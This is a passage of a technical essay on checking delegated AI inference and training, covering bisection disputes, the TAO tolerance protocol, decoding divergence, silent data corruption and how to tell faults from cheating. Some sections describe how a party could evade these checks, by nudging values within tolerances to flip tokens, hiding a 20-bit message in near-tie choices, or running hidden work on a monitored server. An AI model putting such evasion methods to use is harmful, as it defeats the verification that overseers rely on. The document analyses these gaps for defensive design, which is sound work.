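Small differences also add up. If a firm's chip adds 0.001 too much at each of 1,000 operators, its result ends up 1 too high, a hundred times the tolerance. Some operators also magnify the differences they receive. Suppose each operator doubles its input, firm A computes exactly, and firm B's chip always rounds up by 0.003:

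| After operator | Firm A | Firm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 4.000 | 4.009 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 8.000 | 8.021 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 16.000 | 16.045 | 0.045 |

The final results differ by more than four times the tolerance, although none of B's operators was off by more than 0.003. Bisection finds that the firms are close after operator 2 and too far apart after operator 3. The referee then runs operator 3, and its verdict depends on whose input it uses. It gets 8.000 from A's 4.000, so B's 8.021 fails, but it gets 8.018 from B's 4.009, so A's 8.000 fails. The exact protocol avoids this because both firms have given the same hash for the input, so the referee has only one input to use.

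Hashes don't show whether two results are close. The SHA-256 hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273, while that of "2" begins d4735e3a. Rounding before hashing doesn't solve the problem, because close values can still round differently. To two decimal places, 0.12499 becomes 0.12 and 0.12501 becomes 0.13. If honest results typically differ by a thousandth of the rounding step, about one entry in a thousand will round differently. In a matrix with 16.8 million entries, that is nearly 17,000 mismatches, and a single one changes the hash. *Game of Coding* (2026) concludes that dispute protocols based on hashes do not work for approximate computing, because they treat honest differences as errors.

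Some researchers have replaced the hash with a fingerprint that two parties can compare for closeness. *TOPLOC* (2025) records 128 of the largest numbers in a model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. But many different states share a fingerprint, so a party that has sent one can later claim a different state that matches it. A dispute needs a commitment that prevents this.

### When rounding changes a word

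Tolerances are even harder to apply to generated text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in the simplest setting the software picks the highest. Suppose two tokens score 12.0001 and 12.0000. On another GPU, rounding lowers the first score by 0.0002, and the software picks the second token. Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so from then on the two machines process different texts. Their numbers no longer have any reason to be close, and no tolerance can reconcile them.

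This happens often in low-precision formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can store between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart, and both scores in the example become exactly 12. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. The two formats produced different texts in 49% to 100% of cases. With the smallest model, 59 of 100 answers to a set of arithmetic problems diverged, and in 30 of those the top two scores were exactly equal in BF16.

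Higher precision greatly reduces divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when a seven-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems under different configurations, over 90% of its answers diverged in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32.

Long texts are more exposed. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a token changes when the switch of hardware shifts the gap between the top two scores by more than the gap itself. If this happens with probability $p$ at each token, a text of $L$ tokens diverges with probability

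$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per token, 63% of 1,000-token texts diverge.

A dispute therefore has to treat the tokens already chosen as part of the input. The checker runs the model on the prompt and the provider's text, and checks whether an honest machine could have chosen each token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks a service this way. Most services choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the checker use the same seed to add the same random numbers to the scores. The checker then measures how far the provider's token scores below its own top token. A gap of 0.0001 looks like rounding, but a gap of 3 looks too large for that. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method reliably detected a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens.

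The limit for an acceptable gap comes from honest runs, so it depends on which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs of one model on two GPU types, they could no longer detect a small change in the randomness setting with their standard score, though they could with another way of combining the gaps. The method is for checking a service over many tokens, not for finding the operator where one answer went wrong.

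### TAO: two tolerances for every operator

TAO, which Yao and colleagues presented at EuroSys in April 2026, does look for that operator. A proposer runs the model in FP32 on its own GPUs, using the GPU maker's libraries. Anyone who reruns the model and gets too different a result may become a challenger. A coordinator holds both sides' deposits and enforces deadlines. The prototype uses an Ethereum contract as the coordinator, but a trusted server would also work. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots of the weights and the computation graph beforehand, along with tolerances for every operator, so nobody can alter them during a dispute.

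TAO has two kinds of tolerance. The first is a mathematical bound on rounding error. IEEE-754 requires the result of each addition or multiplication to be the exact value times $(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is no larger than $u = 2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006, in FP32. For an inner product of three terms, the machine computes

$$\Big(\big(x_1y_1(1+\theta_1) + x_2y_2(1+\theta_2)\big)(1+\delta_2) + x_3y_3(1+\theta_3)\Big)(1+\delta_3).$$

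The first product picks up three such factors and the last picks up two. With $n$ terms, no product picks up more than $n$ factors, in whatever order the machine adds them. The combined factors differ from 1 by at most $\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$, which is close to $nu$. This gives the standard bound, which Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, derive for additions from left to right:

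$$|\mathrm{fl}(x^Ty) - x^Ty| \le \gamma_n \sum_{i=1}^n |x_i y_i|, \qquad \gamma_n \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}.$$

Here $\mathrm{fl}(x^Ty)$ is the computed value. For 4,096 products of size about 1, $\gamma_n$ is 0.00024 and the bound is about 1. If the products have mixed signs, their sum is typically around 64, so the bound allows a relative error of more than 1%.

Real errors are much smaller because some results round up and others down, so their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and zero on average, the factor grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. TAO uses roughly $4u\sqrt{n}$, which cuts the bound in the example to 0.06 and holds with probability at least 99.93% under these assumptions. But in Ipsen and Zhou's experiments with long sums of non-negative numbers, a similar bound based on independence failed. Networks contain such sums, for example when they turn scores into probabilities,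 so an honest proposer's error could in principle exceed the tighter bound.

TAO computes these bounds for one operator at a time. If they were carried through the whole network, each bound would have to include the worst-case error from every earlier operator, and the bounds would become too wide to be useful. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes validity proofs with tolerances, found that such an interval is already tens of times wider than the true error after two matrix products. Its proofs therefore check the inputs of every matrix product, which requires checking about seven times as many values as checking only between layers.

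The second kind of tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of Nvidia GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each operator and each pair of GPUs, they compared the outputs entry by entry and recorded the 1st, 5th, 10th and higher percentiles of the differences, up to the maximum. They kept the largest value for each percentile and multiplied it by three as a safety margin.

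Percentile thresholds constrain a cheating proposer more than a single maximum would. Suppose an operator's threshold is 0.000001 at the 50th percentile and 0.0001 at the 100th. A proposer who shifts every entry by 0.00001 stays well below the maximum but exceeds the 50th-percentile threshold by a factor of ten.

The evidence that 50 inputs are enough is limited, because Yao and colleagues showed only that the median over the inputs had settled. The thresholds use the largest value, which can keep growing as inputs are added. The threefold margin has to cover any such growth.

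### Naming the first offending part

If the challenger's output differs from the proposer's by more than the thresholds, the search begins.

1. The proposer divides the list of operators into $N$ consecutive parts. For each part, it posts hashes of the tensors going in and coming out, and Merkle proofs that the operators and weights belong to the published model.
2. The challenger reruns the parts and compares the actual tensors, not their hashes, with the proposer's. She names the first part whose output exceeds the thresholds.
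3. By naming it, she accepts all earlier parts, and therefore the proposer's numbers going into this one.
4. They repeat this within the named part until one operator is left.

The third step settles whose input to use. Suppose the proposer in the doubling example has a chip that rounds up by 0.003 and also adds 0.100 on purpose at operator 3. With one operator per part and a tolerance of 0.01, the challenger finds:

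| Operator | Proposer's input | Proposer's output | Output she gets from that input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.003 | 2.000 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 2.003 | 4.009 | 4.006 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 4.009 | 8.121 | 8.018 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 8.121 | 16.245 | 16.242 | 0.003 |

She names operator 3. Operator 4 is within the tolerance, although its output is 0.245 away from what an exact run would give.

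When each operator is rerun from the proposer's inputs, all of them can pass even though the final outputs differ a lot. Firm B's honest run ended 0.045 away from A's, but all its operators pass this check. A challenger who disputed B's result would narrow the dispute to a single operator, which would pass, and she would lose. In TAO a result is correct if every operator is within its tolerance, even if the final output is not.

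Yao and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring the thresholds on complete runs, so a late operator's threshold includes the drift that honest machines normally build up before it. Honest challenges are then less likely to fail, but the threshold is too loose at the last check, where everyone starts from the same numbers and so has no earlier drift.

The parties also have to exchange far more data than in an exact search. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 1,000 tokens, one tensor between two layers takes 16 megabytes, whereas in Verde a party would send a 32-byte hash.

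### The last check: a bound or a committee

The disputed operator can be too large for the coordinator to run, so TAO has two ways to settle the dispute. In one, the challenger demands a validity proof if any entry of the proposer's output lies outside the mathematical bound. The proposer must then prove that a standard FP32 computation of the operator gives a result within the bound of the proposer's output, and loses if it can't. Two honest results could differ by twice the bound, because their errors may have opposite signs, but real errors are probably too small for this to matter.

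If the output is within the bound but exceeds the measured thresholds, a committee decides. Each member reruns the operator on the agreed inputs, compares its result with the proposer's, and votes. This takes little computation, because each member runs only one operator out of thousands.

The committee must have an honest majority, which is the assumption that refereed delegation was meant to avoid. If 30% of the people in a large pool are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority about 16% of the time, and a committee of 21 about 2.6% of the time. The risk is smaller than with ordinary voting, because the committee can only decide about one operator within the mathematical bound, and only when a dispute gets that far. In random audits, TAO pays members a fee if they clear the proposer and a share of its deposit if they convict it, so they have a financial reason to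 prefer one verdict unless the two amounts are equal.

### What the tests found

Yao and colleagues tested an image classifier (ResNet-152), a text classifier (BERT-large), a language model with eight billion parameters (Qwen3-8B), and an image generator (Stable Diffusion v1-5). The models' graphs have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

TAO adds little time to an undisputed run. Qwen3-8B took 0.3% longer than usual, whereas reproducible operators roughly doubled inference time for a model of that size. The 0.3% comes from the software's deterministic mode, which TAO turns on to keep each machine's own results repeatable.

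When each round split the disputed computation in half, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger redid between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one model run. For BERT-large, splitting it into 12 parts instead cut the number of rounds to about three. A dispute used about two million gas, Ethereum's unit for measuring computation, or roughly as much as a hundred ordinary payments.

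For the two attention-based models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical bounds. In Qwen3-8B, results from different GPUs typically differed by 0.000001 to 0.00001, while the bounds were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. For ResNet-152, both were around 0.00001.

To see whether a cheat could exploit the tolerances, the researchers attacked every model except Stable Diffusion. The attacker knows the model and the thresholds and adds small changes to the values inside the network, staying within the tolerance at every operator. The aim is to make the model choose a particular wrong class or token. The share of attacks that succeeded depended on the tolerance:

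| Model | Measured thresholds | Bounds that assume independent errors | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The ranges cover targets at different distances from the model's own choice. The often-quoted figure of 2.4% applies to the tighter bounds, which could in principle find an honest proposer at fault. The looser bounds, which never do so, stopped fewer than half of the attacks on BERT-large in the easiest group. Without the committee, TAO would have to either risk penalizing honest proposers or accept weaker protection against attacks.

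No honest run triggered a dispute in 1,000 trials, but the true rate of false disputes could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million requests.

### What an adversary can still do

The 0% result for measured thresholds is weak evidence about near-ties. Yao and colleagues sorted all wrong tokens by how far they scored below the winner, divided them into five equal groups, and picked a random target from each. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest group contains some 30,000. Their figures imply that the average target in that group scored about 18 points below the winner.

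The attacks that failed still narrowed the gap by an average of 0.77 points in that group. If close targets are as easy to move as distant ones, this is enough to swap the top two tokens when the first is up to about twice as likely as the second. With thresholds three times as wide, the attacks narrowed the gap by 2.05 points, which would be enough when the first token is nearly eight times as likely. An attacker probably can't make the model write something absurd, but may often be able to make it choose its second most likely token, which changes the text after it.

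TAO resolves near-ties with a rule fixed in advance, such as always taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. But the rule needs a limit on what counts as a near-tie, and honest machines can land on different sides of it. If the limit is 0.001, one may compute a gap of 0.00099 and apply the rule, while another computes 0.00101 and does not. Du and colleagues tested a similar rule by rounding scores to steps of 0.001 and giving ties to the lower-numbered token. It had no effect on how often BF16 and FP16 agreed, because the two formats' scores typically differed by much more than a step. Every machine in TAO uses FP32, so its rule would probably fail less often, but it would still fail sometimes.

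A simpler policy is to accept any token that scores within the tolerance of the best, but this lets the proposer choose among them. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 near-ties between two tokens, the proposer can choose among about a million texts, enough to hide a 20-bit message. Cankaya objects to tolerances for this reason. Someone who wants to smuggle out information, or to run extra work on a monitored server, can hide it in differences that the checker ignores. Statistical checks can limit how much a cheat hides but cannot reduce it to zero.

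Yao and colleagues argue that small permitted changes do not build up, because the differences between GPUs stayed at about the same level from the first operator to the last. That evidence covers a single pass through a network. They suggest extending TAO to training by finding first the training step and then the operator where the computations diverge, but they did not test this. If the tolerance let a proposer push a weight by 0.000001 in the same direction at each of 100,000 steps, the weight would move by 0.1 in total and every step would still pass.

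Deposits are supposed to deter cheats whom the tolerance does not stop. Suppose a proposer saves an amount $c$ by running a smaller model. Let $d$ be the probability that TAO catches and punishes it, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that TAO punishes an honest proposer. Cheating loses money if the penalty exceeds

$$\frac{c}{d - \epsilon_2}.$$

If cheating saves $1 and TAO catches 5% of cheats, the penalty must be more than $20 to deter cheating. If TAO also punishes 1% of honest runs, the penalty must be more than $25, and if it punishes 5% of honest runs, no penalty is enough. The formula covers only cheats who want to save money. For attackers who want a particular answer, Yao and colleagues assume that an attack costs much more than the fee for the job, and they count no gain from the changed answer. But one of their examples of fraud is a provider that redirects advertisements, and that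 provider may earn far more from the changed answer than from the fee.

### Keeping the thresholds up to date

A threshold holds only for the model, GPUs and libraries on which it was measured. Yao and colleagues call this a minor limitation and suggest approving a list of configurations and measuring the threshold again for each new one. How much work this takes depends on the update. Cankaya found that moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of Nvidia's software changed no bits on one GPU type. The 1% to 5% shifts after the major update from 11.8 to 12.1 were thousands of times larger than the typical differences Yao and colleagues measured, so an honest proposer who made that update would probably lose a dispute.

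The model's owner measures and publishes the thresholds, which gives the owner power over later disputes. An owner who set them too loosely, or included an unusual GPU in the measurements, would give every proposer more room to cheat.

Extra checking cannot make up for a loose threshold. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a checker reruns an AI workflow several times and accepts a claimed result if it is similar enough to the results of the reruns. More reruns did not help the checker catch more fabricated results, but changing the threshold rule did. Both rules tested still accepted some fabrications, including one that reversed a fact.

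### Rival designs

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, compares TAO with the two main alternatives, operators that add in a fixed order and networks that use integer arithmetic. Developers of exact systems reject tolerance on principle. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes an inference service that relies on bit-for-bit repeatable runs, argues that a single differing bit would make it impossible to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty. Solberg writes that approximate checks "answer a different question" from his proofs. His proofs show that a text is the output of one exactly defined function, while a tolerance shows only that an honest machine might have produced it.

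Exactness requires everyone to agree on that function, or on the hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use different GPUs and inference programs, and customers may want to compare providers that have neither in common.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) applies the earlier idea of a measured acceptance region to hardware benchmarks, so that a reader can check a published result without the original machine. For linear operations, it also uses a randomised check with a tolerance based on rounding-error analysis.

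*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) handles honest disagreement differently, by counting mismatches. A prover claims that a model has a certain average score on a large set of inputs, and the verifier narrows the claim down to one input and checks the model's answer there. Honest parties may disagree about a small proportion of inputs, so one mismatch doesn't show that the prover is dishonest, and the verifier repeats the search many times. Suppose honest machines disagree on at most 1% of inputs and a dishonest prover's claimed average is wrong by ten percentage points. At most about 1% of an honest prover's searches end in a mismatch, compared with at least about 9% of the dishonest prover's, so a few hundred searches are enough to tell them apart. This works because each input contributes only a little to the average, so a claim that is wrong by that much requires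 errors on many inputs. The method would not find a single altered operator in a long computation, where one error can change the result.

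## Rounding, fault or deliberate deviation: what a located mismatch shows

Whether a protocol demands identical bits or allows a tolerance, a dispute ends when one party's result fails a check. A company that hired two cloud firms then knows which one lost, but neither kind of protocol determines why that firm's result was wrong. The company needs to know the reason to decide whether to ask for a new run, keep the firm's deposit or warn other customers.

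### What the verdict covers

The company may want to make three claims about the loser, firm B:

- The output of the disputed step does not follow from its input.
- The error arose at firm B.
- Firm B meant it to.

The referee establishes that the output is wrong by carrying out the step.

The inference that the error arose at B holds only if honest runs always give identical bits, the hashes are sound and the specification has only one reading. Even then, the cause could be B's staff, its chips, a bug in a library it installed, the data centre it rents from or someone who has broken into its systems.

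The verdict contains no evidence about intent, because a wrong state has the same hash whether an employee or a worn-out circuit changed the value. Arun and colleagues write that their referee identifies "dishonest" trainers by proving that they reported incorrect output. In cryptography, "dishonest" covers any departure from the protocol, including an accidental one, but a customer or a court would read it as an accusation.

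### The trace each cause leaves

Mismatches are common even where nobody has a reason to cheat. Zhou and colleagues used OpGuard to compare ByteDance's own training runs with reference runs of the same computation, and they describe 11 cases with reliable records. Five came from races, in which threads or GPU queues finish in an order the programmer didn't plan for. Three came from other programming errors, two from an unset option or a changed order of additions, and one from a faulty chip. One of the races is in PyTorch's own code for training word embeddings and has been there for seven years. Two firms using this code could return different weights even though both ran the agreed program as written.

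| Cause | The difference at the disputed step | When the party repeats the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered additions | last digits of many entries, within the rounding bound | same result on the same machine, another on a different GPU type |
| Race between threads | from last digits to a few badly wrong entries | can change from run to run, even on healthy chips |
| Different library version | up to a few per cent, wherever the changed code runs | same result until the version changes |
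| Ambiguous specification | any size, and each result follows from a reasonable reading | same result on any hardware |
| Fault in a chip | any size, sometimes in a regular pattern | often correct, with the error returning only on that chip |
| Cheaper model or lower precision | usually large, in most entries | same result, if the party repeats what it did |
| Targeted change | whatever the party chose | whatever the party chooses |

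An ambiguous specification can be hard to notice. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, two training frameworks disagreed about which tokens count towards the loss. In another, operators returned tensors with padding, extra elements that no later step reads. If a state hash covers the padding, an honest party can lose a dispute over padding values that don't affect the result.

Undeclared compression and swapped models are easier to recognise because, according to Yao and colleagues, they typically produce deviations far outside the rounding bounds. In Verde, different weights would already show up as a different input. The case in the last row of the table is difficult because someone who wants to alter a single gradient can make the change look like a chip fault.

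### How often chips return wrong numbers

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong value without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) distinguishes transient faults, which go away, from intermittent and permanent ones, which often come from defects or ageing in the chip.

The most recent report, Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (October 2026), lists silent corruption among the problems that engineers had to solve before the failure rate of training on AMD's GPUs fell to less than half its peak. It does not give a separate rate for corruption.

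*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) describes a detection system that monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as an invalid loss. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Other checks found one more faulty GPU that the system had missed, and there may be others that nobody found.

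Older figures are similar. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, about 1.4% of them caused by silent corruption. That works out at one corruption every eight days, or one per 3.2 million GPU-hours. Meta may have missed corruption that didn't interrupt a run. Google reported one event every one to two weeks in its clusters. For computers in general, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) quotes Meta's estimate that about one machine in a thousand is affected.

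At Lei and colleagues' rate, a week-long job on 64 GPUs has a 0.55% chance of an incident. A 30-day job on 10,000 GPUs would have 3.7 incidents on average and about a 2.5% chance of none. A single uncorrected incident can change the final weights so that no fault-free rerun will match them. At the larger scale, an honest firm that doesn't check its own work will probably lose a dispute that requires an exact match.

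Most of these faults persist. Every fault that Lei and colleagues' system detected recurred on the same GPU, some after seconds and others after days. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot and failed again a month later. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that only a quarter of the faults they traced appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared about a year afterwards.

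The size of an error is weak evidence of its cause. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) injected faults into a simulated GPU and found that most corrupted values differed from the correct ones in more than one bit. One of Lei and colleagues' GPUs sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity when the correct answer was about −8.6 × 10²⁰. One of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs was never off by more than about a thousandth. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that such corruption may behave like harmless numerical noise.

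Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). According to Zheng and colleagues, these experiments showed that weights can drift badly while the loss looks normal.

### A diagnosis in order

If the company wants to know why firm B's step was wrong, it should begin with the checks that cost least.

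Interpreting a mismatch requires comparing the two firms' setups, which must have the same program, weights, input and random seeds. Verde's node records leave out the library version, while TAO's commitment includes the device type, kernel versions and number format. Zhou and colleagues add easily overlooked items such as the position in the training data, the optimizer's step counter and the order in which GPUs combine their sums. In one of their cases, the software overwrote the step counter when a job resumed, and engineers took three days to discover this.

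Each firm can repeat its own step. If B's second answer differs from its first, the likely causes are a race condition or a faulty chip. If the answers agree, a chip fault is still possible. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, it would take 149 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each faulty GPU, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

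The located step has one advantage over a general test, because faults often appear only with a particular operator, number format and range of values, and the dispute identifies all three. Zheng and colleagues report that generic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault, and it lowered the error rate on two of the GPUs they studied.

A repeat that B runs alone is weak evidence in B's favour, because a cheat can return the right answer the second time and blame a glitch. Somebody else should control the machine during the repeat.

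**Recompute the step in higher precision.** FP64 is so much finer than FP32 that its own rounding hardly matters here. Take the sum of 4,096 products from the previous section, whose FP32 bounds were about 1 in the worst case and 0.06 for independent errors. Suppose FP64 gives 64.0000:

| Result | Distance from FP64 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 64.0001 | 0.0001 | ordinary rounding would explain it |
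| 64.3 | 0.3 | rounding is possible in theory and very unlikely |
| 104 | 40 | rounding cannot explain it |

The comparison can rule out rounding, but it cannot show that rounding was the cause. A chip fault or a deliberate change that shifts the sum by 0.0005 also falls within both bounds.

The check has to use the full precision of the step's arithmetic. A GPU usually adds up a low-precision matrix product in FP32 and then stores the result in BF16, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) explains that this rounding swamps a checksum of the stored numbers. In Lei and colleagues' tests, BF16 checksums caught errors reliably only when they were about 10,000 times as large as those that FP32 checksums caught.

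Swapping the hardware can help identify the cause of a mismatch. Someone other than B runs B's software on another machine of the same type, and runs a trusted copy of the step on B's machine. If the error stays with B's machine, it suggests a faulty chip. If it follows B's software, it suggests a bug, a version difference or a problem in the specification. If it appears in neither test, the cause could be a rare fault or a deliberate change.

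Lei and colleagues traced one error to a single execution unit, a small part of a GPU. The wrong entries lay at regular intervals in the output, mostly four in a row, and only the unit's matrix hardware produced them. A pattern like this that an outsider can reproduce on the chip is close to the best possible evidence of an innocent fault. B shouldn't have to rely on the GPU maker's test, which detected only two of eight faulty machines in the same study.

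Comparing several disputes can help identify the cause of a mismatch. Errors that come from one machine and stop when B replaces it suggest a fault. If unrelated firms lose disputes at the same operator, the cause is more likely to be a library or the specification. Errors are more suspicious if they are spread over many machines and mostly save B money, or if they favour someone who might have paid for them.

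### Tools that do part of the work

OpGuard automates the search for the first difference between two trusted runs. It records a short fingerprint of the tensors at each operator, pairs up the operators of both runs, and reports the first pair whose fingerprints differ. The runs may use different frameworks, compilers or chips, as long as they should carry out the same arithmetic. With OpGuard, engineers needed half an hour to diagnose an error on which they had spent 14 days. A single wrong bit had sent a token to the wrong part of a model, which crashed the program about 30 operators later.

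Zhou and colleagues also tested looser comparisons. When they removed the controls on randomness and order and accepted differences of up to 0.00001, the tool still identified the same operator in 10 of 20 cases. With a limit of 0.001, it did so in 7. TTrace, an earlier tool that compares numbers against thresholds, flagged 11 of the 20 cases and narrowed the fault to about 46 kernels on average.

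These tools are designed for settings where nobody is lying. OpGuard fingerprints a tensor by combining its bits with XOR. This catches accidental errors, but a dishonest party could easily construct a false tensor with the same fingerprint. Strangers in a dispute would need a collision-resistant hash.

Zheng and colleagues' SDCHunter looks for faulty GPUs in two phases, much like Verde. It splits a cluster into two halves that process the same data and compares hashes between large blocks of the network. If the hashes differ, a third set of machines can show which half is wrong. SDCHunter then replays the faulty part layer by layer. It has identified 40 defective GPUs, and engineers can find one in under an hour. ByteDance makes runs repeatable, as SDCHunter requires, by fixing kernels and the order of communication on its own machines. This changed training speed by less than 0.01%, far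 less than the slowdown from operators that must agree across different GPU types.

### Detecting a cheaper model without locating a step

If the company only suspects B of serving a compressed model, it can test B's answers statistically by rerunning the declared model with B's random seed, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

A simplified version of their test, which only counts differing tokens, shows where the errors come from. Assume that 2% of an honest provider's tokens and 8% of a compressed model's tokens differ from the checker's, and that tokens are independent. The 2% rate is close to theirs, and the 8% rate is invented.

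| Tokens checked | Alarm at | Honest providers accused | Compressed models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14 differences | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 600 | 27 differences | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This test can show that B doesn't serve the declared model, but not which operator differs. It also works badly against rare cheating. If B uses the compressed model for one answer in a hundred, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.06%, and a checker who pools the answers would need almost 600,000 tokens to detect the difference with 95% confidence. Bisection, by contrast, needs only one disputed answer to find the altered step.

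Statistics do worse at finding faults during training. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, monitoring the loss and the size of the gradients caught 25% of the defective GPUs but never identified which GPU was at fault. In a second comparison, with injected faults, each measure caught 16% or 17%, on average more than 100 steps late. SDCHunter found all the defective GPUs in the first comparison and caught 91% of the faults in the second, though the first result is partly circular because SDCHunter had helped to identify those GPUs.

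Lei and colleagues' system also warned engineers when numbers only looked unusual. Of 21 such warnings, 11 led engineers to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six more came from one suspicious GPU that passed every offline test.

Meta regards its runs on AMD and Nvidia GPUs as equivalent because their losses agree to within 0.3%. Many faults and small deliberate changes would shift the loss by less than that, so comparing only the final loss would miss them. A harmless change can even shift the loss more than a harmful one. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on 64 GPUs instead of 128, the loss changed by more than it had with a faulty GPU.

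### One mismatch and ten

The following example shows how much a mismatch should change the company's opinion of B. All the rates are invented.

| Type of firm | Share of firms | Mismatches per checked job | Mismatches that fall on valuable jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, healthy machines | 98% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Honest, undetected lasting fault | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Cheats deliberately | 1% | 10% | 50% |

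Before any dispute, the odds that B cheats are 1 to 99. The company checks one job and finds a mismatch. It multiplies each type's share by its mismatch rate and gets 0.00098 for healthy firms, 0.001 for firms with a fault and 0.001 for cheats. The three types are now almost equally likely, so the odds that B cheats have risen to about 1 to 2.

Now suppose the company checks 100 jobs and finds ten mismatches. A healthy firm would produce that many so rarely that the company can ignore the possibility. But a lasting fault is just as likely as cheating to produce ten mismatches, so the odds of intent rise only to 1 to 1. If the company had left lasting faults out of its calculation, it would have put the odds at more than ten trillion to one.

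Which jobs the ten mismatches fall on is more informative than how many there are. If five fall on valuable jobs, which make up a tenth of all jobs, the odds of intent are about 165 to 1. If only one does, the odds are about 1 to 40. A cheat who knows this can scatter false results at random, but then most of them gain the cheat nothing.

The share of firms with a lasting fault matters most here, and nobody has measured it. At Meta's rate of one affected machine in a thousand, about 1% of firms with ten machines would have an affected machine, and the share would be much higher among firms with thousands. Repeated mismatches are therefore weaker evidence of intent for a large firm, unless it screens its machines well.

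### Penalties: for the error or for the intent

The simplest rule, used by rollups and TAO, is that the loser of a dispute forfeits its bond whatever the cause. The referee needs to show only that the output was wrong, which a program can do in minutes, while establishing intent takes people, access to B's machines and often days. The rule also puts the loss on the party best able to prevent the error. B can test its GPUs, fix its kernels and check its own work, and Lei and colleagues' detection system slowed training by only 0.86%.

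Making B liable for all errors, intentional or not, also removes the easiest excuse for cheating. If B had to pay only for intentional errors, it could cheat and blame a faulty chip. The excuse would be believable because a real fault may not recur for millions of runs. B also holds the logs and hardware that could disprove it.

The objection is that honest firms will sometimes pay. For 64 GPUs over a week, a 0.55% chance of an incident and a $100,000 bond give an expected loss of about $550 per run. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is 2.6% of the fee, which a firm can add to its price. For 10,000 GPUs over a month, an honest firm without good detection would lose its bond almost every time, which no firm could price in. Firms would also pay for mistakes that aren't theirs, such as an ambiguous specification.

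The argument for establishing intent is strongest when penalties are large. A client that relies on rare spot checks needs a penalty many times the gain from cheating. It would be hard to defend taking that much from a firm with one worn-out GPU, banning it, or publicly calling it a fraud. Firms that expect such treatment will also hide their faults, and most of what is known about silent data corruption comes from companies that published theirs.

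The two rules can work together. The loser of a dispute could automatically refund the fee and forfeit a bond large enough to cover the damage. Exclusion or a charge of fraud would need more evidence, such as a pattern across disputes or a refusal to let an outsider test the machine. A firm that reports its own error could forfeit less, which would reward firms for checking. That reduction would have to end as soon as someone disputes the result, or a cheat could wait for a challenge and then report the error.

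## When the disputing parties are rival states or laboratories

A firm that loses a dispute with a customer forfeits a deposit, but rival states that want to limit AI development have more at stake and nobody to hold a deposit. Suppose two such states agree to deploy only models that have passed certain safety tests, and each declares what its data centres compute and lets the other check the declarations. No published proposal for such an agreement appears to use bisection, so the following comparison is inferred from the protocol's conditions.

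### Conditions that hold and conditions that fail

Rival states or laboratories meet some conditions more easily than rollup users do. A state that fears its rival's AI has a reason to check even if it never finds a violation, so the verifier's dilemma hardly arises. A treaty names its members, so neither can pose as many claimants. Hash commitments are as binding between enemies as between strangers. Exact reruns of inference are possible if the declaring state avoids race conditions and records its configuration.

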